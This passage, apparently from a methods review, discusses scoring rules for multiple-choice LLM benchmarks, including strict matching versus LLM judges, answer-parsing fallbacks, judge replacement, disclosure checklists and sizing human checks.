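Researchers disagree about which two scoring rules to report. Pall recommends strict matching and a judge, and suggests treating the interval between the two scores as what is known about accuracy. But the true accuracy can fall outside that interval. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the interval has zero width because the two totals were equal, even though the rules gave many conflicting verdicts. Hasan and Lwowski recommend one rule that rejects unparseable answers and one that picks the closest option for them, despite their own evidence that the second rewards non-answers. Their pair shows how much this fallback changes the score, while Pall's is more informative about the effect of wording. Whichever pair they report, authors should name their main score in advance, as Tran did.

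Keeping a judge fixed also conflicts with using the best one available. *ROSE* replaces its judge only when a candidate does better on all four of its accuracy and agreement measures. After a replacement, old and new scores are not directly comparable unless someone regrades the stored responses.

Full disclosure can take a lot of work. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for anyone who uses a judge, covering the model version, prompt and cost, as well as the evaluators' backgrounds and the values behind the criteria. The questions about backgrounds and values matter for judging harmful content or summaries, but much less for checking whether a response names Edward Hopper. Another question is whether users of a commercial judge offer an open-source alternative, which could mean grading everything twice.

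Publishing every response can expose the questions and answers of a private test set, so its owners may have to share the responses only with approved auditors. Human checking need not take long. Hasan and Lwowski estimate about one person-day per benchmark for their procedure, in which people label a sample and a judge that agrees with them labels the rest. A sample of that size can reveal a faulty parser, but it is usually too small to correct each model's score.
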